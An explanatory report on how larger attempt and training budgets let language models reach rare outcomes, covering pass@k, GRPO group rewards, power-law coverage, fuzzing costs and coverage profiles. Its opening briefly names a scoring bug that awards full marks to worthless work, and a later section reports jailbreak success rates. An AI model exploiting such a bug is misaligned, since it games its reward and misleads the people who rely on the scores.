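# How Larger Search and Training Budgets Reach Rare States and Behaviours

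## States, attempts and budgets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The method first became well known for playing board games and video games, and developers now also use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Whatever the task, the system learns only from what it tries. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system that visits only a limited part of its environment gains limited knowledge and therefore makes worse decisions.

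The obvious remedy is to make more attempts, train for longer, or start from more data. All of these take computing time, so in practice there is a budget. The question is whether a larger budget brings a system to rare situations and behaviours that a smaller one would miss, and how. The rare thing may be welcome, like a correct proof that a model writes once in ten thousand tries, or it may be a bug in the scoring program that gives worthless work full marks.

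### From a maze to a written answer

For example, a maze might have ten forks in a row. At each fork, one path leads onward and the other is a dead end that finishes the run. The exit is behind the tenth fork and earns a reward of 1. Every dead end earns 0.

A *state* is the system's situation when it chooses its next action. Here, the state is the fork where the system stands. A *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. An *attempt* is one complete run, from the entrance to the exit or a dead end. An untrained policy might give left and right a probability of 1/2 each at every fork. Its chance of getting out is then (1/2)^10, which is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001.

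When a run gets out, training changes the policy by raising the probability of the turns that led out. After enough successes, the policy takes the right turn nearly every time. Before the first success, training has no successful turns to make more likely, because every run has scored 0.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) applies the same scheme to a language model writing an answer. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. The action is the next token, a word or piece of a word, which is added to the text. The policy is a neural network, and an attempt is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, when an automatic check compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Researchers call training on such rewards *reinforcement learning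 with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and the starting model the *base model*.

The two cases differ enormously in size. A few thousand random runs will almost certainly visit every fork of the maze, so state coverage, the share of all states visited, reaches 100%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the first two tokens of an answer already allow 2.5 billion combinations, so no budget can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

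### Three meanings of "edge"

People who describe a state or behaviour as being at the edge of what a system can reach may mean that it is improbable under the current policy, that it is many correct steps from the start, or that it was scarce in the training data. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

The maze shows how the first two differ. Its exit is ten correct turns deep, and the untrained policy almost never reaches it. After training, the exit is still ten turns deep, but the policy reaches it nearly every time. A state can also be close but rarely reached. A hatch beside the entrance is one step away, but if the policy opens it only once in 100,000 runs, what lies behind it is remote in practice.

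Text that is rare in the training data can still be a likely output for some prompts. Text in a small language may be a tiny fraction of the material used in pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, but a model prompted in that language is likely to continue in it.

In this report, an *edge region* is a set of states or behaviours that the current policy reaches with very low probability, whatever the cause. Depth is one common cause, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a proof takes twenty steps and a model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, the whole proof comes out right about once in 1,250 attempts.

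### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of producing some rare outcome, and that the attempts do not influence each other. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p. All N attempts miss with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one hit:

P(at least one hit in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p = 0.001, roughly the untrained policy's success rate in the maze, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success. A thousand attempts give a 63% chance, so more than a third of such series contain no success. Three thousand attempts give 95%. For any small p, it takes about 1/p attempts to reach a 63% chance and about 3/p to reach 95%.

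As a working definition, a policy's *reach at budget N* is the set of outcomes it is likely to produce at least once in N attempts, which are roughly those with a probability above 1/N in each attempt. Making ten times as many attempts extends the reach to outcomes that are ten times rarer.

The formula can also be used to work out how much a failed search proves. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) considers a problem that a model fails in all 8,192 attempts. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the model's chance of success per attempt is below about 0.00037, or 1 in 2,700.

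The value of p is specific to one outcome on one problem, so an average across problems can mislead. If half of a set of problems have p = 0.002 and the other half have p = 0, the average is 0.001, but no number of attempts will solve more than half of them.

### Is anything strictly out of reach?

A language model gives almost every text a probability greater than zero. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Since e to any finite power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also greater than zero. Wu and colleagues note that this holds for every finite text that the generation rules permit.

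The *support* of a policy is everything to which it gives a probability above zero. Even a very weak model has a proof of any provable theorem in its support, provided the proof fits the length limit, so support alone is a poor guide to what a model will produce in practice. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 in 10^31, which is too low for anyone to sample it by luck. When an output is called "unreachable", it is therefore nearly always unreachable only at the budget in question.

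A common exception arises because many systems cut off unlikely tokens before they sample. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes this as setting the probability of every token outside a chosen subset to zero. In top-p sampling, a popular variant, the subset is the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, often 0.95. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". At a threshold of 0.95, that word alone makes up the subset, so sensible continuations such as "was" become impossible. Wu and colleagues sampled their models at this threshold, so for some of the failures they counted, the sampling rule may have made success impossible even though the network itself allowed it.

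### Counting solved problems

The standard way to measure reach over a set of problems is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

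The hit formula explains the jump. Chen and colleagues show three of the problems, which Codex has a 90%, 17% and 0.5% chance of solving in a single attempt. With 100 attempts, it is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third.

Measuring pass@k takes a little care, because nobody knows the true p. Putting a measured success rate into the hit formula gives a biased result, so Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the correct ones (c), and calculated the chance that a random draw of k answers would include a correct one:

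pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer among 200 and k = 100, the result is 50%, whereas the naive method would give 39%.

A pass@k figure depends partly on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before sampling. For one mid-sized model the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with 100, because most attempts in a large batch are wasted if the answers are nearly identical. Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker, and a correct answer is only useful if something can recognise it. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues had to pick one program without running the tests, they chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, which was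 correct for 44.5% of the problems.

### How a model learns from a group of answers

More attempts at use leave the policy as it was. Training is supposed to change it, and a widely used method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step goes roughly like this:

1. The current policy writes a *group* of answers to the same prompt. An attempt that serves training is usually called a *rollout*.
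2. An automatic check gives each answer a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the common version, divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. The procedure adjusts the network to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, in proportion to its size.

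Older methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which takes less compute. But if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the average is 0, every answer's reward equals the average, and every advantage is 0. If all 16 are right, the average is 1 and every advantage is again 0. In both cases, the group's rewards do not change the model. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) notes that many versions include a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which still has an effect.

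By the hit formula, a group of G rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. When the model solves a problem half the time, nearly all groups of 16 are mixed. At p = 0.001, only 1.6% are, so more than 98% of groups are wasted. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes the same issue with eight rollouts per question, where a hard question yields no correct answer and an easy one uses more rollouts than it needs. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards the uniform groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This makes each step more productive but doesn't help with hard problems, because other problems replace them in the batch.

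A rare success gets a large weight in training. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a correct answer's weight is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right answers in its group. In a group of 16, a single correct answer gets a weight of about 3.9, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. The weight is the same even if the model reached the answer by chance. Mishra and colleagues show that the advantage applies equally to every token, so the filler is reinforced as much as the decisive step.

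### Which budget?

A larger budget can mean more attempts at a task after training. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) splits the training budget into the number of problems per step, rollouts per problem and training steps, which multiply to give the total number of rollouts. A larger budget can also mean more distinct problems, or more pre-training data, which shapes the model's probabilities before any reward training begins.

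The total number of attempts can be much larger than the number of attempts per question. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained its model R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers each, for 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. But the run passed through its question set only 1.6 times, so each question got about 26 attempts on average. Assume for simplicity that probabilities stayed where they started. A general habit that appears in one answer in a thousand, whatever the question, would then show up about 5,300 times, but a solution to one particular question, with the same probability per attempt, would have less than a 3% chance of showing up even once.

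### Three views

Researchers disagree about what increasing these budgets achieves. Some argue that with enough attempts, anything with a probability above zero eventually turns up. Others argue that pre-training fixes the range of answers a model can reach, and that reward training only makes some answers within that range more frequent and others less so. A third group argues that steering the search matters more than increasing its amount, because undirected attempts use most of any budget on states and behaviours the system has already reached.

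## The view that enough attempts reach rare outcomes

If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a problem, 3,000 attempts will very probably include a solution, without anyone retraining the model or working out why it usually fails. A proof or a working program is useful even if it turns up only once. On this view, a rare success depends mainly on budget, and anyone who can fund enough attempts and recognise a good one will get it.

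Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made the first systematic measurement of what a model can reach through repeated attempts. The title refers to the old idea that a monkey hitting typewriter keys for ever would eventually type any given text. Unlimited attempts would eventually produce any output the model gives a nonzero probability, so the researchers wanted to know how much a practical number can do.

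### What 10,000 attempts achieve

Brown and colleagues chose five tasks on which an answer is either right or wrong. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and MATH contains harder ones. MiniF2F requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. CodeContests contains programming competition problems. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 issues reported in real software projects, which a model has to fix by editing the code.

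On the first four tasks, the researchers ran two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model 10,000 times per problem. Each attempt at SWE-bench Lite is a long exchange with a set of editing tools, so they made only 250 per issue, using the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. No attempt had access to the results of another.

The DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system of the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43% with a single attempt. Some of the weakest models gained the most. Between one attempt and 10,000, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

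That last figure needs some caution because only the final answer counts on MATH, and it is often a short number, so 10,000 attempts include many lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had given to GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a far stronger model than Pythia, and GSM8K is easier than MATH, so this result is weak evidence about Pythia's reasoning.

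Several attempts with a weak model can also be cheaper than one attempt with a strong model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for the whole of SWE-bench Lite and solved 29.6% of the issues. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. At the same rate, 250 attempts per issue with DeepSeek would cost $540, fifty times as much as five attempts, and would solve a little less than twice as many issues.

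For most models and tasks, a simple curve describes the results. If c is the share of problems solved at least once and k is the number of attempts per problem, then

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers that Brown and colleagues fitted separately for each model and task. Not everything fits. The curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F strays visibly from the formula. All eight Pythia models solved none of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps, as the researchers suggest, because Pythia's training data contained less code.

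Each Pythia model failed 1.4 million times in a row, which puts its average success rate at no more than about 2 in a million, and possibly at zero. The researchers used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 on this task, which may have ruled out some correct programs altogether.

### Why the average improves so slowly

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) solved a puzzle about the fitted curve. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. With p = 0.01, the chance of failing 1,000 times in a row is about 1 in 23,000. But the average over many problems falls much more slowly, as a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same number, which may be only two or three.

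Both patterns can hold at once because problems differ in difficulty. For example, a model might solve four problems at average rates of once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The expected share still unsolved is 81% after 10 attempts at each problem, 57% after 100, 32% after 1,000 and 9% after 10,000. The chance that a given problem is still unsolved drops quickly once the attempts reach the number it typically needs. Because that number varies so much between problems, the overall share falls gradually, and the hardest problems make up nearly all of what is left.

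For a large collection of problems, let f(p) be the density of success rates, which describes how many problems have a success rate close to p. The expected unsolved share after k attempts is then

U(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is almost zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero matters, because the model has already solved nearly everything else. Suppose that near zero f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. (This b is positive, and corresponds to the size of the negative exponent in the fitted curve.) *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation, which substitutes z = kp:

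U(k) ≈ ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) · C·(z/k)^(b−1) · dz/k = C·k^(−b) · ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz

The last integral does not contain k. It is a fixed number, written Γ(b), so the unsolved share falls as k^(−b).

A shorter argument gives the same result. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are roughly those with a success rate below 1/k. With the density above, the share of problems with a success rate below any small x is proportional to x^b. Setting x = 1/k shows that the unsolved share is again proportional to k^(−b).

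The exponent b is therefore smaller when more of the problems have success rates near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1, and making 100 times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of 100. If b = 0.5, the same increase cuts it only by a factor of 10. A model that leaves 20% of problems unsolved after 100 attempts would then leave 2% after 10,000 and 0.2% after a million.

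Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the link holds in both directions, so a power law in the average also implies a density of this shape near zero. They found roughly this shape in the data, both for Pythia on MATH and for attempts to jailbreak chatbots, which means getting them to give harmful answers they are supposed to refuse. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data, because its failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attackers had succeeded on every prompt within their budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average down.

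The derivation assumes that success rates can be tiny but that no sizeable group of problems has a rate of exactly zero, where extra attempts do not help. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalysed Brown's data and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts each. Each of these results is compatible with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 or of zero. They show that, without assumptions about the hardest problems, results from n attempts per problem generally do not determine the share that would be solved with more attempts, so a smooth curve up to 10,000 attempts is weak evidence about the share solved after a million.

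### More training makes each attempt worth more

Brown's experiments held each model fixed. Brown also compared models from the same family and found that their coverage curves looked alike, except that a weaker model's curve sat further to the right when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, a weak model can match a strong one at any level of success by making a constant multiple of the strong model's attempts, say 30 times as many.

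*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a weak model needs a growing multiple of a strong model's attempts to match it. On HumanEval, the same 164 programming problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex, the share solved again follows a power law in the number of attempts, but the slope gets steeper with more training compute. If a strong model has an exponent of 0.6 and a weak one has 0.3, each tenfold increase in the strong model's attempts requires a hundredfold increase in the weak model's attempts to keep up.

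*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simplified mathematical model, where training reduces the number of very hard cases that determine the outcome when the number of attempts, k, is large. Brown and colleagues overlaid the curves to compare their shapes, whereas the later work fitted the effect of training compute directly, so the growing multiple seems more credible, at least for programming. Either way, attempts and training are not interchangeable at a fixed rate, and a developer who relies on attempts alone may need more and more of them to make up for not having a better model.

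### The rising cost of new discoveries

Software testers had earlier encountered the same relationship between the number of attempts and rare outcomes. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and checks for crashes, which often point to security holes. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for several years and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser.

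In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzing tools on almost 300 programs, collecting data from more than four years of processor time, to measure the effect of adding machines. They found that extra machines would find the same bugs much faster. Bugs that took one machine nearly six hours would take 512 machines less than a minute.

To find a fixed number of additional new bugs in the same time, a tester had to multiply the number of machines. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so it rents 2.5 million for a month and finds five new critical ones. After Google fixes these, an attacker who wants to find five more would need about 250 million machines, possibly more.

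The expected number of bugs found with n inputs is the hit formula added up over all the bugs:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

Here pᵢ is the chance that a single input triggers bug i. If each tenfold range of pᵢ contains about the same number of bugs, then each tenfold increase in n finds about the same number of new ones. Similarly, each tenfold increase in attempts solved roughly one more of the four problems above.

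Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling the time in records of long runs, so that six hours on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, which makes their cost estimates optimistic. The cost rose exponentially even though the fuzzers kept any input that reached new code and used it as a starting point for further inputs.

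The pattern was less regular for some programs. For Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, one measure of code coverage did not differ between 8 machines and 64. For libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage suddenly began to rise faster after a long run. Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months and found two phases of steady growth with different slopes. This would be expected if a rare input had opened up a previously unreached part of the program, although they do not establish the cause.

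A defender of the quantity view can accept all this, because a rising price is a problem only if the outcome isn't worth it, and finding a critical browser bug may well be worth it. Attempts also get cheaper over time, and Brown and colleagues point out that generating thousands of answers to the same prompt costs less than running thousands of separate chats, because the computer can process the answers together.

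But exponential costs put some outcomes beyond what any buyer can afford. One DeepSeek attempt cost 0.72 cents, so at that price an outcome with a probability of one in a trillion would take about $7 billion of attempts before it became likely. Many of the texts a language model can produce are far rarer than that.

### Recognising a rare success

Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, and Lean's proof checker is close to one. Brown and colleagues had no such tool for mathematics problems stated in words, and tried three common substitutes. The simplest was to take the most frequent answer. The second was to take the answer scored highest by a reward model, a network trained to score answers. The third was a vote weighted by those scores.

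On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and for 98.4% in 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from any of the three methods for selecting an answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. Almost all of the gain from the hundredfold budget was lost because the methods could not identify the correct answers.

If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, voting over more attempts only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. With a reward model, the problem is that more samples include more wrong answers that happen to score well. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) compares ways of choosing from a set of samples and concludes that neither voting nor picking the highest score can be relied on to benefit from more samples. It proposes a combined method that can.

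When correct answers are rare enough, most of the answers that even a good checker accepts can be wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 10 are correct and about 100 are wrong but accepted. Only about one in eleven accepted answers is correct, and increasing the number of attempts to a million would not change this proportion.

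*More Bang for the Buck* proposes a way to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems, and reports that the method keeps its advantage with an unreliable checker as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. The checker in the example easily meets this condition, but ten out of eleven answers it accepts are wrong.

Tests for computer code are somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues found 34 issues in SWE-bench Lite whose tests gave different results on the same code from one run to the next, so a bad fix could pass by chance. They ran these tests 11 times and used the majority result. The overall trend looked much the same when they left these issues out.

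CodeContests had the opposite fault. For 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. The tests may therefore have rejected correct programs that Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote for some of the 87 problems it "never solved".

None of this weakens the quantity view where the checker is close to perfect, as in formal proof. But it does mean that the high coverage figures on word problems are an upper limit, and that paying for attempts without a checker mostly wastes money.

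### Ten thousand attempts can amount to far fewer

The hit formula also requires that attempts don't influence one another. Brown's experiment meets this condition because its attempts ran separately, but many practical systems don't. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states the condition and excludes methods in which a model reviews its earlier answers, repairs code after seeing an error message, or adapts a jailbreak to the last refusal.

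When attempts depend on one another, a large budget can contain far fewer independent attempts than its size suggests. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 leads to a proof. If 10,000 agents each choose a plan separately, at least one will almost certainly choose a plan that works. If the agents instead form 100 teams and each team follows one plan, they make only 100 independent choices, and the chance that any team has a working plan is about 10%.

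Dependence between attempts can also help, because an agent can avoid approaches it has learned don't work and build on useful partial results. Brown and colleagues list feedback from checkers and access to earlier attempts as likely improvements to their own method. The success rate then rises as the work goes on, and the hit formula underestimates the chance of success. But the result then depends partly on how information passes between attempts, so the number of attempts alone explains less of it.

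### The mathematics results of 2026

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest search so far that supporters of this view can cite. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speeds in a finite time.

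About 10,000 agents worked at the same time and found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started. They produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it, so recognising a success was not a problem.

Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried that week would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million.

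However, this was closer to one very large attempt than to 10,000 separate ones, so it did not test the hit formula. The 10,000 agents belonged to one group whose members could write to each other, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. People at OpenAI used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from different groups and pass them on. They also moved agents over from other problems when Navier–Stokes began to look promising, and replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through.

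In the same effort, OpenAI gave its agents some "easier" problems, including whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours, or roughly 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes work used as many as 880,000 agent-hours, and the larger group of agents on it also had the Euler solution to work from.

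OpenAI gives no result for a smaller group of agents on the harder problem, and a company racing to solve a famous problem has little reason to test one. Its account therefore doesn't show how much of the budget was necessary. The problem may have needed 10,000 agents, or 500 might have solved it in a week once they had the Euler solution.

There is other evidence that the choice of method mattered. In August, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had reached their own breakdown result for the Euler equations with help from Anthropic's models. According to Scientific American, they started from an approach that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out, in which the outside force makes the equations break down. People had therefore chosen which part of the search space to explore before the models started.

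OpenAI's work on other open problems that year used far smaller budgets. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported new results on ten problems and estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at an earlier model's prices. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. Without that number, the ten successes could be due to a very capable model or to trying a very large number of problems and failing on most of them.

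In its next release, in October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

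If each group of results corresponds to about one problem, the model solved or substantially advanced around 9% of the problems it tried, mostly without repeated attempts. The success rate per attempt had probably gone up because the model was better, since this was clearly not a weak model making thousands of attempts at each problem.

The October results still depend partly on the number of attempts, though. Trying 4,000 problems at a 9% success rate will produce hundreds of results, even if nobody can predict which problems will be solved. Three hours of thinking also allows a lot of search within one attempt, since a model can try an approach, drop it and start on another. To separate the effect of the better model from that of the longer search, OpenAI would have to give an older model the same problems and the same three hours.

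## The view that pre-training sets the reach and reward training reweights it

OpenAI's October results suggest that a better model needs fewer attempts, so it matters what determines a model's success rate. Some researchers think reward training can raise the rate only for solutions the base model already produces occasionally. As in the maze, a solution that never appears in the model's attempts earns no reward, so nothing makes it more likely next time.

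If this view is right, more training steps might raise a success rate from one in 100 attempts to one in two, but they would not help with a solution that the base model produces once in a trillion attempts.

### What reweighting could do in principle

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study training that aims for a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The policy that does best by this measure has a simple form:

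new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the answer's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to", since the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the probability of every correct answer to a question rises by the same factor. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero.

But reweighting can greatly increase a tiny probability. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a million to about 2%. Since a language model gives almost every text some probability, ideal reweighting could bring nearly any answer within reach.

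Real training falls far short of ideal reweighting because it has to estimate from samples which answers to give more weight. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 26 attempts per question. If the right answer had a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt, it would almost certainly not appear among them. What the model samples during training therefore sets the practical limit.

Even this limit is not quite absolute. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer shifts probability to other answers, including ones the model has never sampled. The model also uses the same network for all questions, so reinforcing a success on one changes the probabilities of answers to others.

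### Base models catch up when both get many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the case for this view prominent and was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They argued that if reward training teaches new ways to reason, the trained model should solve problems that the original cannot solve even in many attempts.

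With one attempt per problem, the reward-trained models did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

The gap also grew during training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. Over 450 steps, the share it solved in one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They concluded that the base model's reasoning limits what the trained model can do.

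Some of their results don't fit this pattern. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the same model solved 96.2% of the problems in 256 attempts before training and 97.2% after 150 training steps. It fell below 96.2% only later in training. The model trained with Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms they tried, scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on all three problem sets.

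Lucky guesses explain little of the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. Raising the trained models' sampling temperature until their answers were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between them, so the trained models' lower variety does not fully explain it.

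The evidence that trained models only repeat the base model's reasoning is weaker. Yue and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, a measure that is low when the tokens are probable on average. The perplexity was about as low as for the base model's more typical answers. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a rare idea. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

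AlphaGo Zero started from random play and surpassed every human at Go. Yue and colleagues argue that language models differ because the number of possible texts is enormous. Without pre-training, a model would almost never write anything that earns a reward. Pre-training makes rewards possible, but it also keeps the search near the text the model already tends to write, because text that departs far from it is mostly nonsense and scores 0.

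They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on answers written by a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The network itself therefore did not set the limit on the base model's reach.

### Measuring what pre-training leaves within reach

Developers usually judge pre-training by the average loss, which is high when a model gives low probability to the text that actually comes next. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that this can be a poor guide to later success. They propose the *coverage profile*, the probability that a good answer is at least N times rarer under the model than under a reference distribution:

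Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

In this formula, x is a random prompt, y is an answer drawn from the reference distribution π, and π̂ is the model. A low coverage profile is good. If π gives good answers, the coverage profile is roughly the share of cases the model is likely to miss in N attempts.

The average loss is the average of log(π/π̂), known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, plus a constant that no model can reduce. A model can lower this average by getting better at common questions while getting worse at a few rare ones. The coverage profile counts only the cases where π/π̂ is N or more.

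For example, suppose every question has one right answer, which the reference distribution always gives. Early in training, a model gives each right answer a probability of 5%. Later, it gives the right answer a probability of 90% on nine questions out of ten, but only one in a million on the rest.

| | Early model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.00 | 1.48 |
| Coverage profile at N = 100 | 0% | 10% |
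| Solved in 1 attempt | 5% | 81% |
| Solved in 100 attempts | 99.4% | 90% |

The later model has half the loss and succeeds far more often in single attempts, but it solves fewer questions in 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained models on a reasoning task about graphs (networks of points and links). The KL divergence kept improving during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. Both measures predicted success in N attempts about equally well when N was small, but the coverage profile was the better predictor when N was large.

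A low loss does guarantee some coverage. For any N of at least e, Chen and colleagues prove that

Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e)

The proof uses X = log(π/π̂). The quantity X − 1 + e^(−X) is never negative, and it is at least log N − 1 whenever π/π̂ is at least N. Its average under the reference distribution is at most the KL divergence, because the average of e^(−X) is at most 1. It can therefore reach log N − 1 = log(N/e) in at most a fraction KL / log(N/e) of cases.

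In the example, the bound for the later model at N = 100 is 41%, and the true value is 10%. The bound soon becomes useless for long answers, because the KL divergence of a whole answer tends to grow with its length. At a KL divergence of 5, the bound falls to 10% only after about 10^22 attempts. But on the graph task, coverage did not get worse with length. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the loss over whole answers is large.

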